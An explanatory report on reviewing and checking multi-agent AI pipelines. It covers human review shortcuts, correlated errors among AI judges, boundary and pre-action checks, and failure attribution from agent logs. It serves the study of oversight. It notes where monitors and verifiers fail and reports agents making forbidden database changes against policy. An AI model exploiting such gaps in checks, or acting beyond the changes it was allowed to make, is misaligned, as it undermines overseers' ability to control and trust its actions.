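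The developers said this review was difficult because agents produced a lot of code, which took longer to understand than code the developers had written themselves. An agent asked to fix one problem might also change other parts of the program, so a developer who wanted to be sure had to review everything again after each correction.

To cope, many used shortcuts:

- They read the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
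- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's explanations or its summary of changes.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject well enough to judge.

Each shortcut saves time but misses a particular kind of error. A good plan does not help if the agent departs from it, and tests catch only the faults they cover. Skimming is likely to miss a mistake that is one plausible number among many. The last shortcut is a case of lacking evidence, because the reviewer does not know enough to recognise a mistake. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the code "looked legit".

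Another developer read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, rather than taking shortcuts. The interviews don't show how many errors either approach missed. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and agents have since taken on much longer tasks.

The volume of work may also wear reviewers down. Reid and colleagues warn of decision fatigue, in which people scrutinize repeated requests for approval less and less until they approve them by reflex. They add that reviewers may eventually lose the skills they need to judge the work. These warnings are plausible, but they are based on research into other kinds of automation, not on measurements of people reviewing multi-agent pipelines.

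The evidence on time pressure is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, cites some earlier experiments in which people relied more on automated systems when they were short of time, and others in which they relied on them less. There is better evidence that people skip material when there is a lot of it. Even in Wu and colleagues' short sessions, one participant did not check the final spreadsheet because it was long, and another did not read every customer comment. Limiting each reviewer's workload might reduce skipping, but it would not supply missing evidence.

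### When the reviewer is another AI

An AI reviewer could help when there is too much to review, because it can read a long report in seconds and does not get bored, but it needs the sources just as a person does and may not look closely unless told to. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two models reviewed scientific papers in which researchers had planted 145 errors. The models found only a small fraction of them, though a one-sentence instruction to verify the work roughly doubled the number they caught. Both models were old, and newer ones would probably do better.

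AI reviewers may also mistake fluent writing for good work. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked literature reviews written by people above those written by models. An AI judge reversed this order and rated GPT-5.2's reviews far above the human ones. The study used only one judge and did not calibrate it against human ratings.

More fundamentally, a reviewing model can make the same errors as the model it reviews, such as misreading the same confusing table. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) documents this in question answering, where a model acting as judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge and, in some cases, of models from the same company as the judge.

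Different models often make the same mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites an analysis of one set of tests in which two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would match a third of the time.

Adding more AI reviewers therefore provides less reassurance than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked ten AI judges, made from five small models with two prompts each, which of two answers was better. They then estimated how many independent judges would provide the same amount of information, using the formula

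n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0 would mean that the judges' errors were unrelated. With ten judges and a correlation of 0.206, the result is about 3.5.

Stronger models made fewer errors but shared more of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies and were each right 91% to 93% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three judges provided about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

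Strong judges can still be a good choice, since the majority vote of these three was right more often than that of a larger group that mixed strong and weak models. The mistake is to treat their agreement as several independent confirmations. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when their answers were similar. That confidence is partly justified, but less so if both agents find the same things difficult.

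Using a different model for the review may help somewhat. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by one model. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors. When a different model did one of the two reviews, they found 56.7%. But this was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the benefit may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The evidence is also weak because the records of the same-model reviews were incomplete.

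### What only the finished product reveals

Final review can catch some errors that no check of a single step would find. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DeliverBench*, gave agents 11 professional projects, such as an audit and a refinancing. In each project, one agent worked through a series of subtasks, building on its own earlier files as new material and client feedback arrived. The final deliverable was a package of files, and several packages contradicted themselves:

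- In an audit, the summary said that nobody had verified whether the data were complete, but a detailed working paper still claimed a complete sample.
- In a financial review, the agent recorded a corrected payment in a note but left the old amount in the table used for calculations.
- In a data project, the closing memo said that some data had arrived, while the task list still gave their absence as the reason for delay.
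- In an interior design project, the client replaced a dressing table with a chest of drawers, but the list of current decisions still kept the dressing table.

A careful reader could catch all four errors just by comparing the files. An earlier check might have missed them, because some of the statements were correct when the agent wrote them. For example, the decision to keep the dressing table became wrong only when the client changed the request.

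Good work on individual steps often did not produce a good package. Liu and colleagues tested seven combinations of model and harness on the 11 projects. Of the 77 resulting packages, 69 scored lower than the average for their subtasks. Claude Opus 5, which had the best final results, averaged 79.8 out of 100 on the subtasks and 65.0 on the packages. This gap suggests that approving each piece is a poor substitute for reviewing the whole package, though it doesn't measure how much quality the agents lost between steps, because the two scores use partly different criteria.

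Reviewing the whole package also shows whether the recipient can use it. In a forensic investigation, Claude Opus 5's files agreed perfectly with one another and scored 88.8 for individual quality. But the package scored only 60 for meeting the project's delivery requirements, partly because it did not explain clearly enough what still needed authorisation or how to proceed from review to release. Someone checking one file at a time could easily miss this, because the files have to be read together to see whether they tell the recipient what to do next.

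Agreement between the files is weak evidence that they are right. Liu and colleagues point out that several files can repeat the same unsupported value, just as every part of the cost report relied on the same wrong figure.

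## How much do checks between steps help, and where should they go?

A check between steps can stop an error before later agents build on it. These checks seem to help a great deal, but how much depends on what the checker can compare the output with and what happens after it finds a problem.

### Moving the check earlier

The most direct evidence comes from Singh and Pawar's experiment with 346 planted errors. They compared runs of their pipeline with no checks, with an end check on the final report, and with a boundary check at each of the three handoffs.

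| Version | Errors surviving in the final report | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 210 | 60.7% |
| End check | 202 | 58.4% |
| Boundary checks | 56 | 16.2% |

The end check made almost no difference, while the boundary checks removed most of the errors. Of the errors, 159 survived with the end check but not with the boundary checks, and only 13 survived with the boundary checks but not with the end check.

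Each boundary check was a simple program that used no language model. It compared the numbers in an agent's output with reference values and accepted differences of up to 2%. When a number did not match, the program marked it as wrong and added an instruction to use the corrected figure. The three checks together added about 0.9 seconds to a run.

Later agents did not always follow the instruction. The checks detected 76.9% of the planted errors, but only 54.0% of them were replaced with the right figure. Singh and Pawar think missing numbers are the main reason these reports got lower quality scores than those with only an end check. False alarms were too rare, at 0.4%, to explain much of the difference. Singh and Pawar suggest giving the next agent the correct value directly, which sounds sensible but is untested.

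### Timing and the power to correct

Singh and Pawar conclude that when a check happens matters more than whether it happens at all. Their comparison can't establish this, because the two kinds of check also differed in whether an error could be corrected. After a boundary check found an error, another agent still had work to do and could correct it. The end check ran after the last agent had finished, so it could only detect errors. A fairer comparison would include an end check that sent the report back to the agents.

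Such a check would probably have done much better than the one tested, because a program with the correct figures still found 67.1% of the errors in the final report when the pipeline had no checks.

A final check that can reject work can stop many errors. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) describes one that reviewed agents' completed work on retail tasks. It rejected 83 of 137 wrong results (61%), but also 16 of 92 correct ones (17%). As a result, a wrong result passed as a success in 21% of runs, compared with 58% in a minimal set-up without the check.

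But agents completed only slightly more tasks correctly in the set-up with the check (40.2%) than in the minimal one (37.9%), so the check mostly turned false successes into visible failures. This is still useful, since a firm can redo a job that it knows has failed. However, the check also rejected correct work, including 7 of 17 correct results in a smaller test on airline tasks.

Even if end checks could send work back, early checks would still catch errors when there is less to correct. At the first handoff, the pipeline would only have to replace the $71 million. In the finished cost report, it would also have to recalculate the trend and rewrite the explanation about supplier prices, and an agent might easily fix the number but leave the explanation in place.

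### What the checker can compare the output with

Singh and Pawar took their questions from FinanceBench, a public test set in which people had already answered each question and picked out the supporting passage in the company's filing. This gave their checks an unusually good source of reference values. A firm asking a new question would have the filing but no list of correct figures, because it would be using the research agent to find them.

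A checker in a real pipeline would therefore have to find the right page, choose the right line and read it correctly, all of which the research agent may have just failed to do. The 16.2% survival rate is what boundary checks can achieve once somebody has done this work. A firm would probably benefit less from adding a checking agent that has to look up each figure itself.

Some firms have reliable reference data for part of the work, such as a price list, a customer database or a signed contract. This data exists before the pipeline runs, so a program can compare an agent's output with it. *Maat* proposes checks of this kind to catch an invented discount before it becomes an incorrect invoice, or the wrong patient's identity before other agents use it.

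Checkers do much worse when they have only the work and their own judgement. In *TeamBench* (2026), AI verifiers read other agents' files once and decided whether to approve the work. Across 1,083 runs, they approved 49.4% of the work that a separate grader failed and rejected 6.6% of the work that it passed. The worst of the three models, Gemini-3 Flash, approved 77% of the failing work.

The paper concludes that these verifiers do not work as a quality gate. This is a little harsh, because a cheap check that stops half of the bad work and rarely rejects good work could be worth having. The danger is that people and later agents may treat the verifier's approval as proof that the work is good. A firm would be unlikely to make this mistake if it knew that its verifier approved half of all bad work, but few firms will have measured that rate.

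### Why three checks did little better than one

Singh and Pawar also propose a formula for how many errors get past a series of checks. If *s* is the share of errors that escapes a given check, then with three checks

survival = *s*₁ × *s*₂ × *s*₃

Their first check detected 75.4% of the errors, the second 51.7% and the third 10.7%. The shares that escaped were therefore 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%, and the formula gives

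0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106

or 10.6%. The three checks together should have caught the other 89.4%.

The three checks actually caught 76.9% of the errors. The formula treats the checks as independent, which means the second check is as likely to catch an error the first one missed as any other error. In practice, the checks tended to miss the same errors. The first check alone caught 75.4%, so the second and third together seem to have added only 1.5 percentage points, or about five of the 346 errors.

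This is not surprising, because all three checks used the same program and the same reference values. If the program failed to recognise an oddly written number at the first handoff, it would probably fail again at the second. (The final survival rate, 16.2%, is lower than the 23.1% that escaped detection, presumably because later agents dropped some of the undetected numbers for other reasons.)

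The third check's 10.7% is probably low because the earlier checks had already removed most of the false numbers, leaving few to find. When no earlier check had intervened, a similar program found 65.0% of the planted errors in the writing agent's output. That result makes this explanation likelier than Singh and Pawar's interpretation that nearly 90% of errors are beyond recovery by the time the writing agent has finished.

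The experiment also doesn't show that only the first handoff needs a check. The researchers planted every error in the research agent's output, so they didn't measure how much later checks help by catching new mistakes from the analyst or writing agents. In a real pipeline, those agents make mistakes too.

Later checks would probably add more if each looked for a different kind of error. In the cost report, the first check could compare the $71 million with the accounts, and the second could redo the analyst agent's division. The third could trace every explanation in the text to a source, which would flag the remark about supplier prices that a program that only matches numbers would miss.

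### Checking everything or only some outputs

Checking every output is expensive, so a firm may want to check only those that seem most likely to be wrong. In *Structure Before Intelligence*, Acharya, Al Amin and Qin (2026) compared several policies for deciding which results an automated scientific workflow may release. One of their two workflows recalculated figures from a published comparison of genetic-analysis software, and the other simulated epidemics. In each workflow, an early step fed two branches that each produced one result.

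The researchers ran each policy on the same 60 test cases, which should have produced 120 results. They planted faults that affected 55 of these. Some faults changed a single result without setting off any mandatory check, while others were in the shared early step and spoiled both results. The table shows what each policy released. Cost is the average per test case, in units the researchers assigned to each action.

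| Policy | Correct results released | Wrong results released | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run all checks, stop everything at the first failure | 48 | 0 | 13.0 |
| Run all checks, stop only the affected branch | 64 | 0 | 15.5 |
| Run mandatory checks, repair failures | 83 | 37 | 11.1 |
| Repair failures, add checks by risk, ignoring earlier steps | 51 | 0 | 15.8 |
| Repair failures, add checks by risk, including earlier steps | 100 | 0 | 19.7 |
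| Repair failures, add a similar number of checks at random | 101 | 3 | 21.8 |
| Repair failures, check every candidate output | 112 | 0 | 25.2 |

The third policy used the fewest resources and was the only one to release many wrong results. It was meant to add checks when a result came close to its permitted error, but it never added any, so it relied on the mandatory checks alone. All 20 results that depended on a faulty shared step were wrong when released.

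The other policies show how much the response to a failed check matters. The second policy ran every check but could only block faulty results, so it released none of those 20. The fifth policy detected the faults, repaired them and released all 20 correctly. Both policies avoided releasing anything wrong, but the difference is large for a user who needs the results.

The fifth policy, which assigned checks by risk, used 31% fewer added checks than checking everything, but it also released 12 fewer correct results. Acharya and colleagues set the cost of a wrong release at 150 units and the cost of failing to deliver a correct result at 30. With those weights, checks and failures together cost about 30 units per case under the risk-based policy, 29 when everything was checked, and 122 with the mandatory checks alone. The risk-based policy's saving on checks was roughly offset by its loss of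 correct results.

It is also unclear whether the risk estimates identified the right outputs to check. Random checking let three wrong results through and risk-based checking let none through, but with only 60 cases this could be chance. Risk estimates that did not account for earlier steps worked badly on the genetics workflow, where the policy using them released only 2 of 60 results correctly and withheld all 20 that came from fault-free cases.

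These findings are a best case for checking. The same team designed the faults and the checks, and the checks raised no false alarms during development. Nearly half of the results were faulty, which makes checking look more useful than it would in a pipeline that rarely fails. The finding that blocking and repairing have separate benefits should hold more widely than the exact numbers.

A firm can also choose what to check by looking for disagreement between agents. But agents that share a wrong source may all repeat its error, as Kurni (2026) points out in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*. A firm that checked only close votes would miss these cases, and would do better to check the shared source before the agents vote.

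The same reasoning favours checking any output that many later steps will use. Singh and Pawar recommend placing checks where parallel branches merge and before an agent writes to a shared memory. They tested only a straight chain of agents, so they did not measure the effect of either placement. The invented contact list in the AI Village supports checking before writes to shared memory, since the list became much harder to correct once four agents had stored it.

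### Checks before an action that is hard to undo

A check just before an agent cancels a booking or issues a refund seems natural, because a mistake there does immediate damage. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested such checks on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. Agents talked to simulated customers and could change a database, but a policy document set out which changes were allowed. Some tasks required the agent to refuse.

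Each task ran under four conditions:

- With no check, the agent could change the database freely.
- With verification, another model looked at each proposed change, but the change went ahead even if the model objected.
- With correction, the agent received the objection and could try again up to twice, after which its last attempt went ahead.
- With safe termination, an attempt that still failed was blocked and the conversation ended.

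Only the last condition could actually prevent a change that the agent insisted on making.

Without checks, agents made a forbidden change in 11.1% of conversations. Nearly all of these were in the airline tasks, where the rate was 19.3%, compared with 0.8% in the shop tasks. The full set of checks did not significantly reduce forbidden changes for either agent model, GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1 mini. The most promising result came from GPT-4.1 mini on the airline tasks. In matched runs, 11 forbidden changes happened only without the checks and 4 only with them, a difference that could easily be chance.

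In the shop, the checks may have made outcomes worse. With GPT-4.1, 17 matched runs had the right outcome (a change when one was due, or a refusal when one was not) only without the checks, and 4 only with them. This difference was also not significant once Im allowed for the number of comparisons, but the records of individual conversations suggest a possible cause.

To save space, the software gave the checking model only the last 20 messages of a conversation, cut each one to 800 characters, and kept just 8 messages if the total was still too long. In one conversation, a customer asked for a legitimate change to an order, but the order's status appeared at character 950 of a message and was cut off. The checking model rejected the change five times, mostly because it could not confirm the status, and the system blocked the change. In another conversation, the software removed the messages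 in which the customer had proved their identity.

This kind of cut affected the shop more because its database returned longer records. About 59% exceeded 800 characters, compared with 28% for the airline. Im did not measure how many failures the cuts caused, or repeat the experiment without them. The checks did not help in this study, but checks with complete evidence might have. The agents and the checking model were also from April 2025, and newer models would probably break the rules less often.

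The study also tested AI judges that read the conversations afterwards. Two people reviewed a sample and confirmed 11 forbidden changes. A judge based on GPT-4.1 mini passed all 11, even when it had the policy document. The much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol passed 6 without the document. With the document it caught all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations in which the agent had done everything right. A judge that rejects so much correct work would be hard to use as a check before every change.

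A simple rule, which compared whether the task called for a change with whether the agent had made one, did better. It caught all 11 forbidden changes and wrongly failed only 2 of the 55 correct conversations. But this success follows partly from the definitions, because the reviewers classed a change as forbidden when the task did not call for it. The rule also missed 25 cases in which a change was due but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time.

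The rule works only if someone has specified in advance whether each task calls for a change, as the benchmark's designers did. Im suggests that a firm could specify this for each type of request. That would work for questions about opening hours, which should never change a booking, but not for cancellations, which the airline allows only in some cases. A check on cancellations has to test the conditions, such as the fare type and the date of booking, and it needs access to the records that contain them.

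### An objection to judging steps on their own

All of these checks assume that someone can judge an intermediate output before seeing where it leads. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Pay for the Fault, Not the Flow*, arguing that a step can meet its requirements and still lead the workflow to a wrong answer, or violate them and lead to a right one. On this view, only the final outcome shows whether a step helped.

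In their example, one agent has to identify which images contain a particular piece of information. It names two images, as the task required, but neither contains the information and the final answer is wrong. In a second attempt, the agent correctly replies that none of the images contains it, and the workflow reaches the right final answer. Because this reply doesn't identify any useful images, a checker that scored both attempts against the task's requirement would score the wrong reply higher.

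The requirement in the example had no place for the answer "none", so a true answer could not satisfy it. A badly written requirement like this can mislead a checker. But a checker who opened the two images would have seen that the first attempt was wrong, even before the final answer came in.

Guo and colleagues use local checks themselves. Their system sets conditions for each step's inputs and outputs and checks them while the workflow runs. If an output fails, the system tries another agent, and if an input fails, it divides the task differently. With one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, these imperfect checks and the repairs they triggered raised average accuracy slightly, from 22.2% to 23.8%. Adding a search of the whole workflow for suspicious steps after a failed run lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

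The objection is stronger for outputs whose value depends on what comes next. A plan that looks inefficient may be the only one that works, and a search that finds nothing may stop the next agent from wasting time. A checker that rejects such outputs because they look wrong could do harm. It is safer to check something narrower, such as whether a plan covers every part of the request.

Other outputs have a right answer that does not depend on later events. These include figures copied from a document, sums, contract prices, customers' identities, and records of whether somebody gave an approval. Suppose the research agent had misread the company's costs as $64 million instead of $63 million. The report would still have shown a fall from $66 million, and the manager might have made the same decision. But the figure would be wrong, and the error might change a decision based on a later report.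 A firm can check these outputs at the handoff without predicting what effects they will have.

### How much a check is worth

A check is worth paying for if it prevents more loss than it causes. Suppose that a research agent gets 4% of its figures wrong, that each wrong figure costs the firm $400 on average, and that a check would catch and correct 75% of them. The expected saving per figure is

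0.04 × 0.75 × $400 = $12

so the firm should pay at most $12 to check each figure. The $400 has to be an average over all wrong figures, including those that would have disappeared or that the manager would have caught anyway. Otherwise the firm would credit the check with preventing losses that were never going to happen.

False alarms lower this limit. If the check wrongly rejected 17% of correct figures, as the end check did with correct results in the retail tasks, and each false alarm cost $20 to sort out, false alarms would cost 0.96 × 0.17 × $20, or about $3.26 per figure. The firm should then pay no more than $8.74. Delay lowers the limit further if the report is urgent.

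A program that matches numbers against a database costs far less than this, but a check by a language model may not. In *Sherlock* (2025), adding an AI verifier to a single output multiplied the cost by up to 53.2 and the waiting time by up to 28.9. The costs add up if a firm puts a verifier at every step. If the original step cost one cent, a fifty-fold increase would still be trivial next to a $400 loss, but if the step cost a dollar, the check would no longer pay for itself.

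Checking every step can also bring little benefit. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) reports that a coding agent solved 75.5% of its tasks without help, and 76.2% when it proposed three possible actions at every step and a verifier chose between them. The second setup cost 2.16 times as much in total. If this small gain is real, each extra task solved cost as much as about 166 ordinary runs.

The verifier cut the average number of steps from 46 to 38, but this saved less than the checks cost. Telling the agent about the verifier and asking it for varied proposals was even worse, and the success rate fell to about 70%. Checking every step may have added so little because coding agents can often test their own work by running it. An agent that copies figures from a scanned document can't test its work this way, so the same spending on checks might help more there.

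The $12 limit also applies only to the first check. If Singh and Pawar's second and third checks had been independent of the first, they would have caught another 14.0% of errors, which in this example would have been worth up to 0.04 × 0.14 × $400, or $2.24 per figure. They actually added about 1.5 percentage points, which would be worth $0.24. A firm with money left after paying for the first check should probably spend it on a different kind of check, such as recalculating the analyst agent's percentages, rather than on repeating the first.

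## Can the agent and step that caused a failure be identified?

Investigators can often identify the agent that caused a failure, but the exact step is much harder to find. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) had recent AI models read the logs of failed runs. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent for 67% of short logs and 82% of long ones, but the right step for only 51% and 36%. Accuracy depends heavily on what the pipeline recorded and how the cause is defined.

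### The decisive step

Suppose that after the manager approves the fictional cost report, a colleague points out that the company's suppliers cut their prices that year. The writing agent looks responsible because the error was noticed in its sentence about supplier prices, but removing that sentence would leave a report that still shows costs rising by 7.6%. Redoing the calculation wouldn't help either, because the analyst agent divided correctly. But if the research agent had reported $63 million instead of $71 million, the analyst agent would have found a fall of 4.5%, and the writing agent would have had no rise to explain.

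Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, turned this kind of reasoning into a definition that many later studies use. Let Z be 1 if a run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Take a failed run, replace the action at step t with a correct one, keep everything before it, and let the later steps follow from the change. If Zₜ is the outcome of the altered run, the mistake at step t is decisive when

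Z = 1 and Zₜ = 0

Several steps may pass this test. The decisive step is the earliest of them:

t* = min { t : Z = 1 and Zₜ = 0 }

If the cost report counts as a failure because the costs and the trend are wrong, then t* = 1, the research agent's step.

*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a less obvious case. A group of agents had to find which region sold the most infant formula in the first quarter of 2024, and wrongly answered "North". Some code had failed to run at step 6, and a small model that read the log attributed the failure to that step. The decisive step was step 2, where a web-browsing agent had fetched a file with the wrong date, but this became apparent only at step 11. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a 2026 guide, warns against this kind of mistake, pointing out that blaming the last visible error confuses detecting a fault with causing it.

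Two investigators could read the same log correctly and still blame different agents if they define the decisive step differently. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. Suppose the firm had added a checking agent to compare the research agent's figure with the accounts, and this agent missed the error in the $71 million figure. Under Zhang, Yin and colleagues' definition, the research agent's step is still decisive, because a correct figure there would have prevented the failure. Under Chen, Wang and colleagues' definition, the checking agent is responsible, because the run could have recovered until that agent missed the error.

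### The first benchmark

To test whether AI models can find decisive steps, Zhang, Yin and colleagues assembled Who&When, a collection of 184 logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The tasks were questions that required work such as searching the web or reading files. Of the logs, 126 have at most ten steps, and each of these comes from a team of agents that a program put together for that question. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a general-purpose system with five agents, and have up to 130 steps.

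Three experts divided the logs among themselves. For each log, they named the agent and step responsible, explained why, and noted whether they were sure. They then discussed the uncertain cases until everyone agreed, and checked one another's work. This took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per log. The work was difficult partly because the log alone often wasn't enough. If an agent had failed to find something online, the experts had to visit the websites to see whether the information was there.

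The researchers tried three ways of using a model to find the agent and step:

- Whole log: the model reads everything at once, then names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- Repeated halving: the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then does the same with that half until one step remains.

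The table shows the results with GPT-4o, averaged over the two kinds of log and over tests with and without the correct answer to the original question.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

People often quote the best accuracy figures together, 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step, but they come from different methods. The 14.2% is only slightly better than guessing, and reading the whole log identified the step less often than guessing would.

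Naming the agent is easier than naming the step, partly because an agent may act many times in a run, and a model that picks the wrong one of its steps still gets the agent right. Comparing what all the agents did also helps, and this is easier when the model reads the whole log. However, GPT-4o was poor at finding one detail in a long text. Reading step by step kept it focused on a single action, but it had to judge each action before seeing what followed from it.

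Long logs were especially difficult. Reading step by step found the right step in 20.4% of the short logs but only 7.9% of the Magentic-One logs, and all three methods scored close to zero on the longest logs. Reading the whole log found the exact step in only 4.4% of the Magentic-One logs, but it came within five steps in 43.1% of them, which could still save an investigator a lot of reading.

Combining two methods also helped. The model read the whole log to choose an agent, then examined only that agent's steps one at a time. It found the right step in 12.3% of the Magentic-One logs, but the combination used almost nine times as much text as reading the whole log once.

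These methods are more useful for finding patterns across many failures. All three correctly identified which Magentic-One agent caused the most failures, even though they were often wrong about individual runs. A firm could use such results to decide which agent to improve first, but it shouldn't rely on them to explain one bad report.

### Better ways to search a log

AgenTracer tests possible causes directly through counterfactual replay, rerunning a recorded workflow with one step changed to see whether the failure disappears. An AI analyst receives the failed log, any error messages and the correct answer. Starting with the first step, it proposes a small correction that does not give away the solution, and the agents continue from there. If they still fail, the analyst tries the next step. The decisive step is the first one whose correction leads to success.

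Replay takes a lot of computation and, in this form, requires the correct answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore used it to produce training examples for a model that could diagnose failures from the log alone. They also took successful runs, corrupted a random step in each, and kept the runs that then failed. This gave them more than 2,000 failed runs with the decisive step labeled.

They used these runs to train Qwen3-8B, a small model. They rewarded it for naming the right agent and for getting close to the right step. A guess d steps away received a step reward of exp(−d²/2), which is 1 for the exact step, 0.61 for a neighbouring step and 0.14 for one two steps away. When the researchers gave the trained model's diagnoses to several agent systems, success rates rose by 4.8 to 14.2 percentage points. This is some evidence that the diagnoses were useful, whether or not they named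 the exact step.

*Where Did It All Go Wrong?* (Banerjee, Nair and Borogovac, 2025) addresses the length of the logs instead. In its method, ECHO, a program prepares a view of the log centred on each step. This view shows neighbouring steps in full, steps a little further away as conclusions or brief outcomes, and the rest only as milestones. Three AI analysts with different instructions then assess the log. One might blame an agent only on strong evidence, while another looks for faults that several agents share. They vote on which agent and step caused the failure, and more confident votes count for more. The analysts all use Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they may make the same errors.

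A log lists steps in order, but an agent may use a result from much earlier in the run. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces CHIEF, a method that first works out which steps depended on which. A model divides the log into subtasks, notes what each agent observed, thought, did and produced, and links steps where one used another's output. It also describes what a good result for each subtask would have looked like. CHIEF then searches for the cause of the failure backwards from the end of the log, narrowing from subtasks to agents to steps.

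When CHIEF finds a suspicious step, it checks whether the problem came from that step's input. In the cost report, the analyst agent's 7.6% is wrong, but it follows correctly from the $71 million, so the search would move back to the research agent. The accounts given to the research agent showed $63 million, so the error must have started with that agent. CHIEF also disregards mistakes that a later agent corrected.

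CHIEF's developers call this counterfactual reasoning, but a model only judges what would have happened, and nobody reruns the workflow. The method also uses worked solutions from the same two collections of questions that Who&When draws on. The developers left out the solution to the question under investigation, but a firm may have no comparable solutions for its own work.

*VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) starts with the type of error rather than the agent, because some failures are visible only by comparing several agents' work. It turns each of 14 error types into a statement, such as that an agent departed from the task's requirements. A model reads the whole log and decides whether the evidence supports the statement, contradicts it or is inconclusive. If the evidence supports it, the model names the agent or agents responsible. The method allows for several errors in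 one run but does not identify the step where an error occurred.

VerifyMAS reports F1 scores, which range from 0 to 100 and fall when a method names wrong answers or misses right ones. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on Who&When, the score for naming agents fell from 53.1 to 49.1, while the score for naming both the agent and its error rose from 6.8 to 7.3. On Aegis-Bench, another set of failed runs, the agent score rose from 41.3 to 53.6. Starting from error types seems to help in some settings, but correctly matching agents with errors is still rare.

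### How accurate is attribution now?

Most of these methods have results on Who&When. The table also includes FAMAS, which reruns a failed task many times and looks for actions associated with failure. "Short" refers to the 126 logs from automatically assembled teams, and "long" to the Magentic-One logs.

| Method | Agent, short | Step, short | Agent, long | Step, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
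| Whole log, GPT-4o | 54.3% | 12.5% | 55.2% | 5.3% |
| FAMAS | 55.6% | 23.8% | 62.1% | 41.4% |
| ECHO | 68.8% | 28.8% | 68.4% | 28.1% |
| AgenTracer | 69.6% | 42.9% | 69.1% | 20.7% |
| CHIEF | 76.8% | 52.0% | 77.6% | 29.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, plain prompt | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

The methods from FAMAS to CHIEF had access to the correct answer, which an investigator may not have. Without it, CHIEF's step accuracy on short logs falls from 52.0% to 45.6%. The methods also use different models, so the table doesn't show how much of the progress comes from better methods.

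The last row suggests that much of the improvement comes from better models. With a plain prompt, Claude Opus 5 found the step that caused the failure about as often as CHIEF did with an elaborate search and an older model. Zheng and colleagues got similar results from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, which found the step in 52.4% of short logs and 35.7% of long ones. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 63 short logs and 28 long ones. With so few long logs, a single one changes the long-log score by 3.6 points, so small differences mean little. The labels have been public since 2025, so newer models may have seen some of them in training.

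*It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower figure, saying that attribution methods find the decisive step in only about a third of failed runs. It cites Chen, Wang and colleagues, who tested several methods on 220 failed runs from three agent systems. The figure matches the best average in that study, 33.3%, which one method achieved with full records, the correct answer and the ability to rerun the workflow. Without the correct answer, the same method found the step in 27.6% of runs.

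The study came out in April 2026 and tested models including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, so the figure probably understates what the best models can do now. But it is still close to Claude Opus 5's result on long logs, so "about a third" is a reasonable estimate for long runs with good records, though too low for short ones.

A model's internal activity may also contain information about the faulty step that its answers leave out. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to find the faulty step from this activity. Qwen 2.5 7B's written answers identified the right step in at most 14.3% of the short logs, while a probe identified it in 47.6%. The researchers then used the model's internal signals to steer its answers, which raised its accuracy to 30.2%. The probe was trained on other labelled logs from the same benchmark, so it may have learned where in a log the labelled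 mistakes tend to occur as well as what a mistake looks like.

### Which records make attribution possible

Many logs contain what each agent produced but not what it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested how much this matters by removing the inputs (including each agent's instructions and the messages it could see) and the system information (such as the agents' roles and tools) from their logs.

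| Information in the log | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No system information | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

The failing step is hardest to identify when the log omits inputs. If the log of the cost report contains only outputs, an investigator can't tell whether the research agent misread a clear page or received an illegible scan. The researchers also re-examined the 184 logs in Who&When, which mostly lack inputs, and judged that at least 21% did not contain enough information for a reliable diagnosis. Some of the low scores on that benchmark may therefore be due to incomplete logs rather than the attribution methods being tested.

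Early errors are hard to find even with good records. In the Magentic-One runs, the researchers' tool found 52% of the decisive steps in the last third of a run, but only 8% of those in the first third. A late error often leaves a failed action or an obvious contradiction nearby, while an early one, such as a bad division of the task, may have no visible effect until other agents have done a lot of work based on it.

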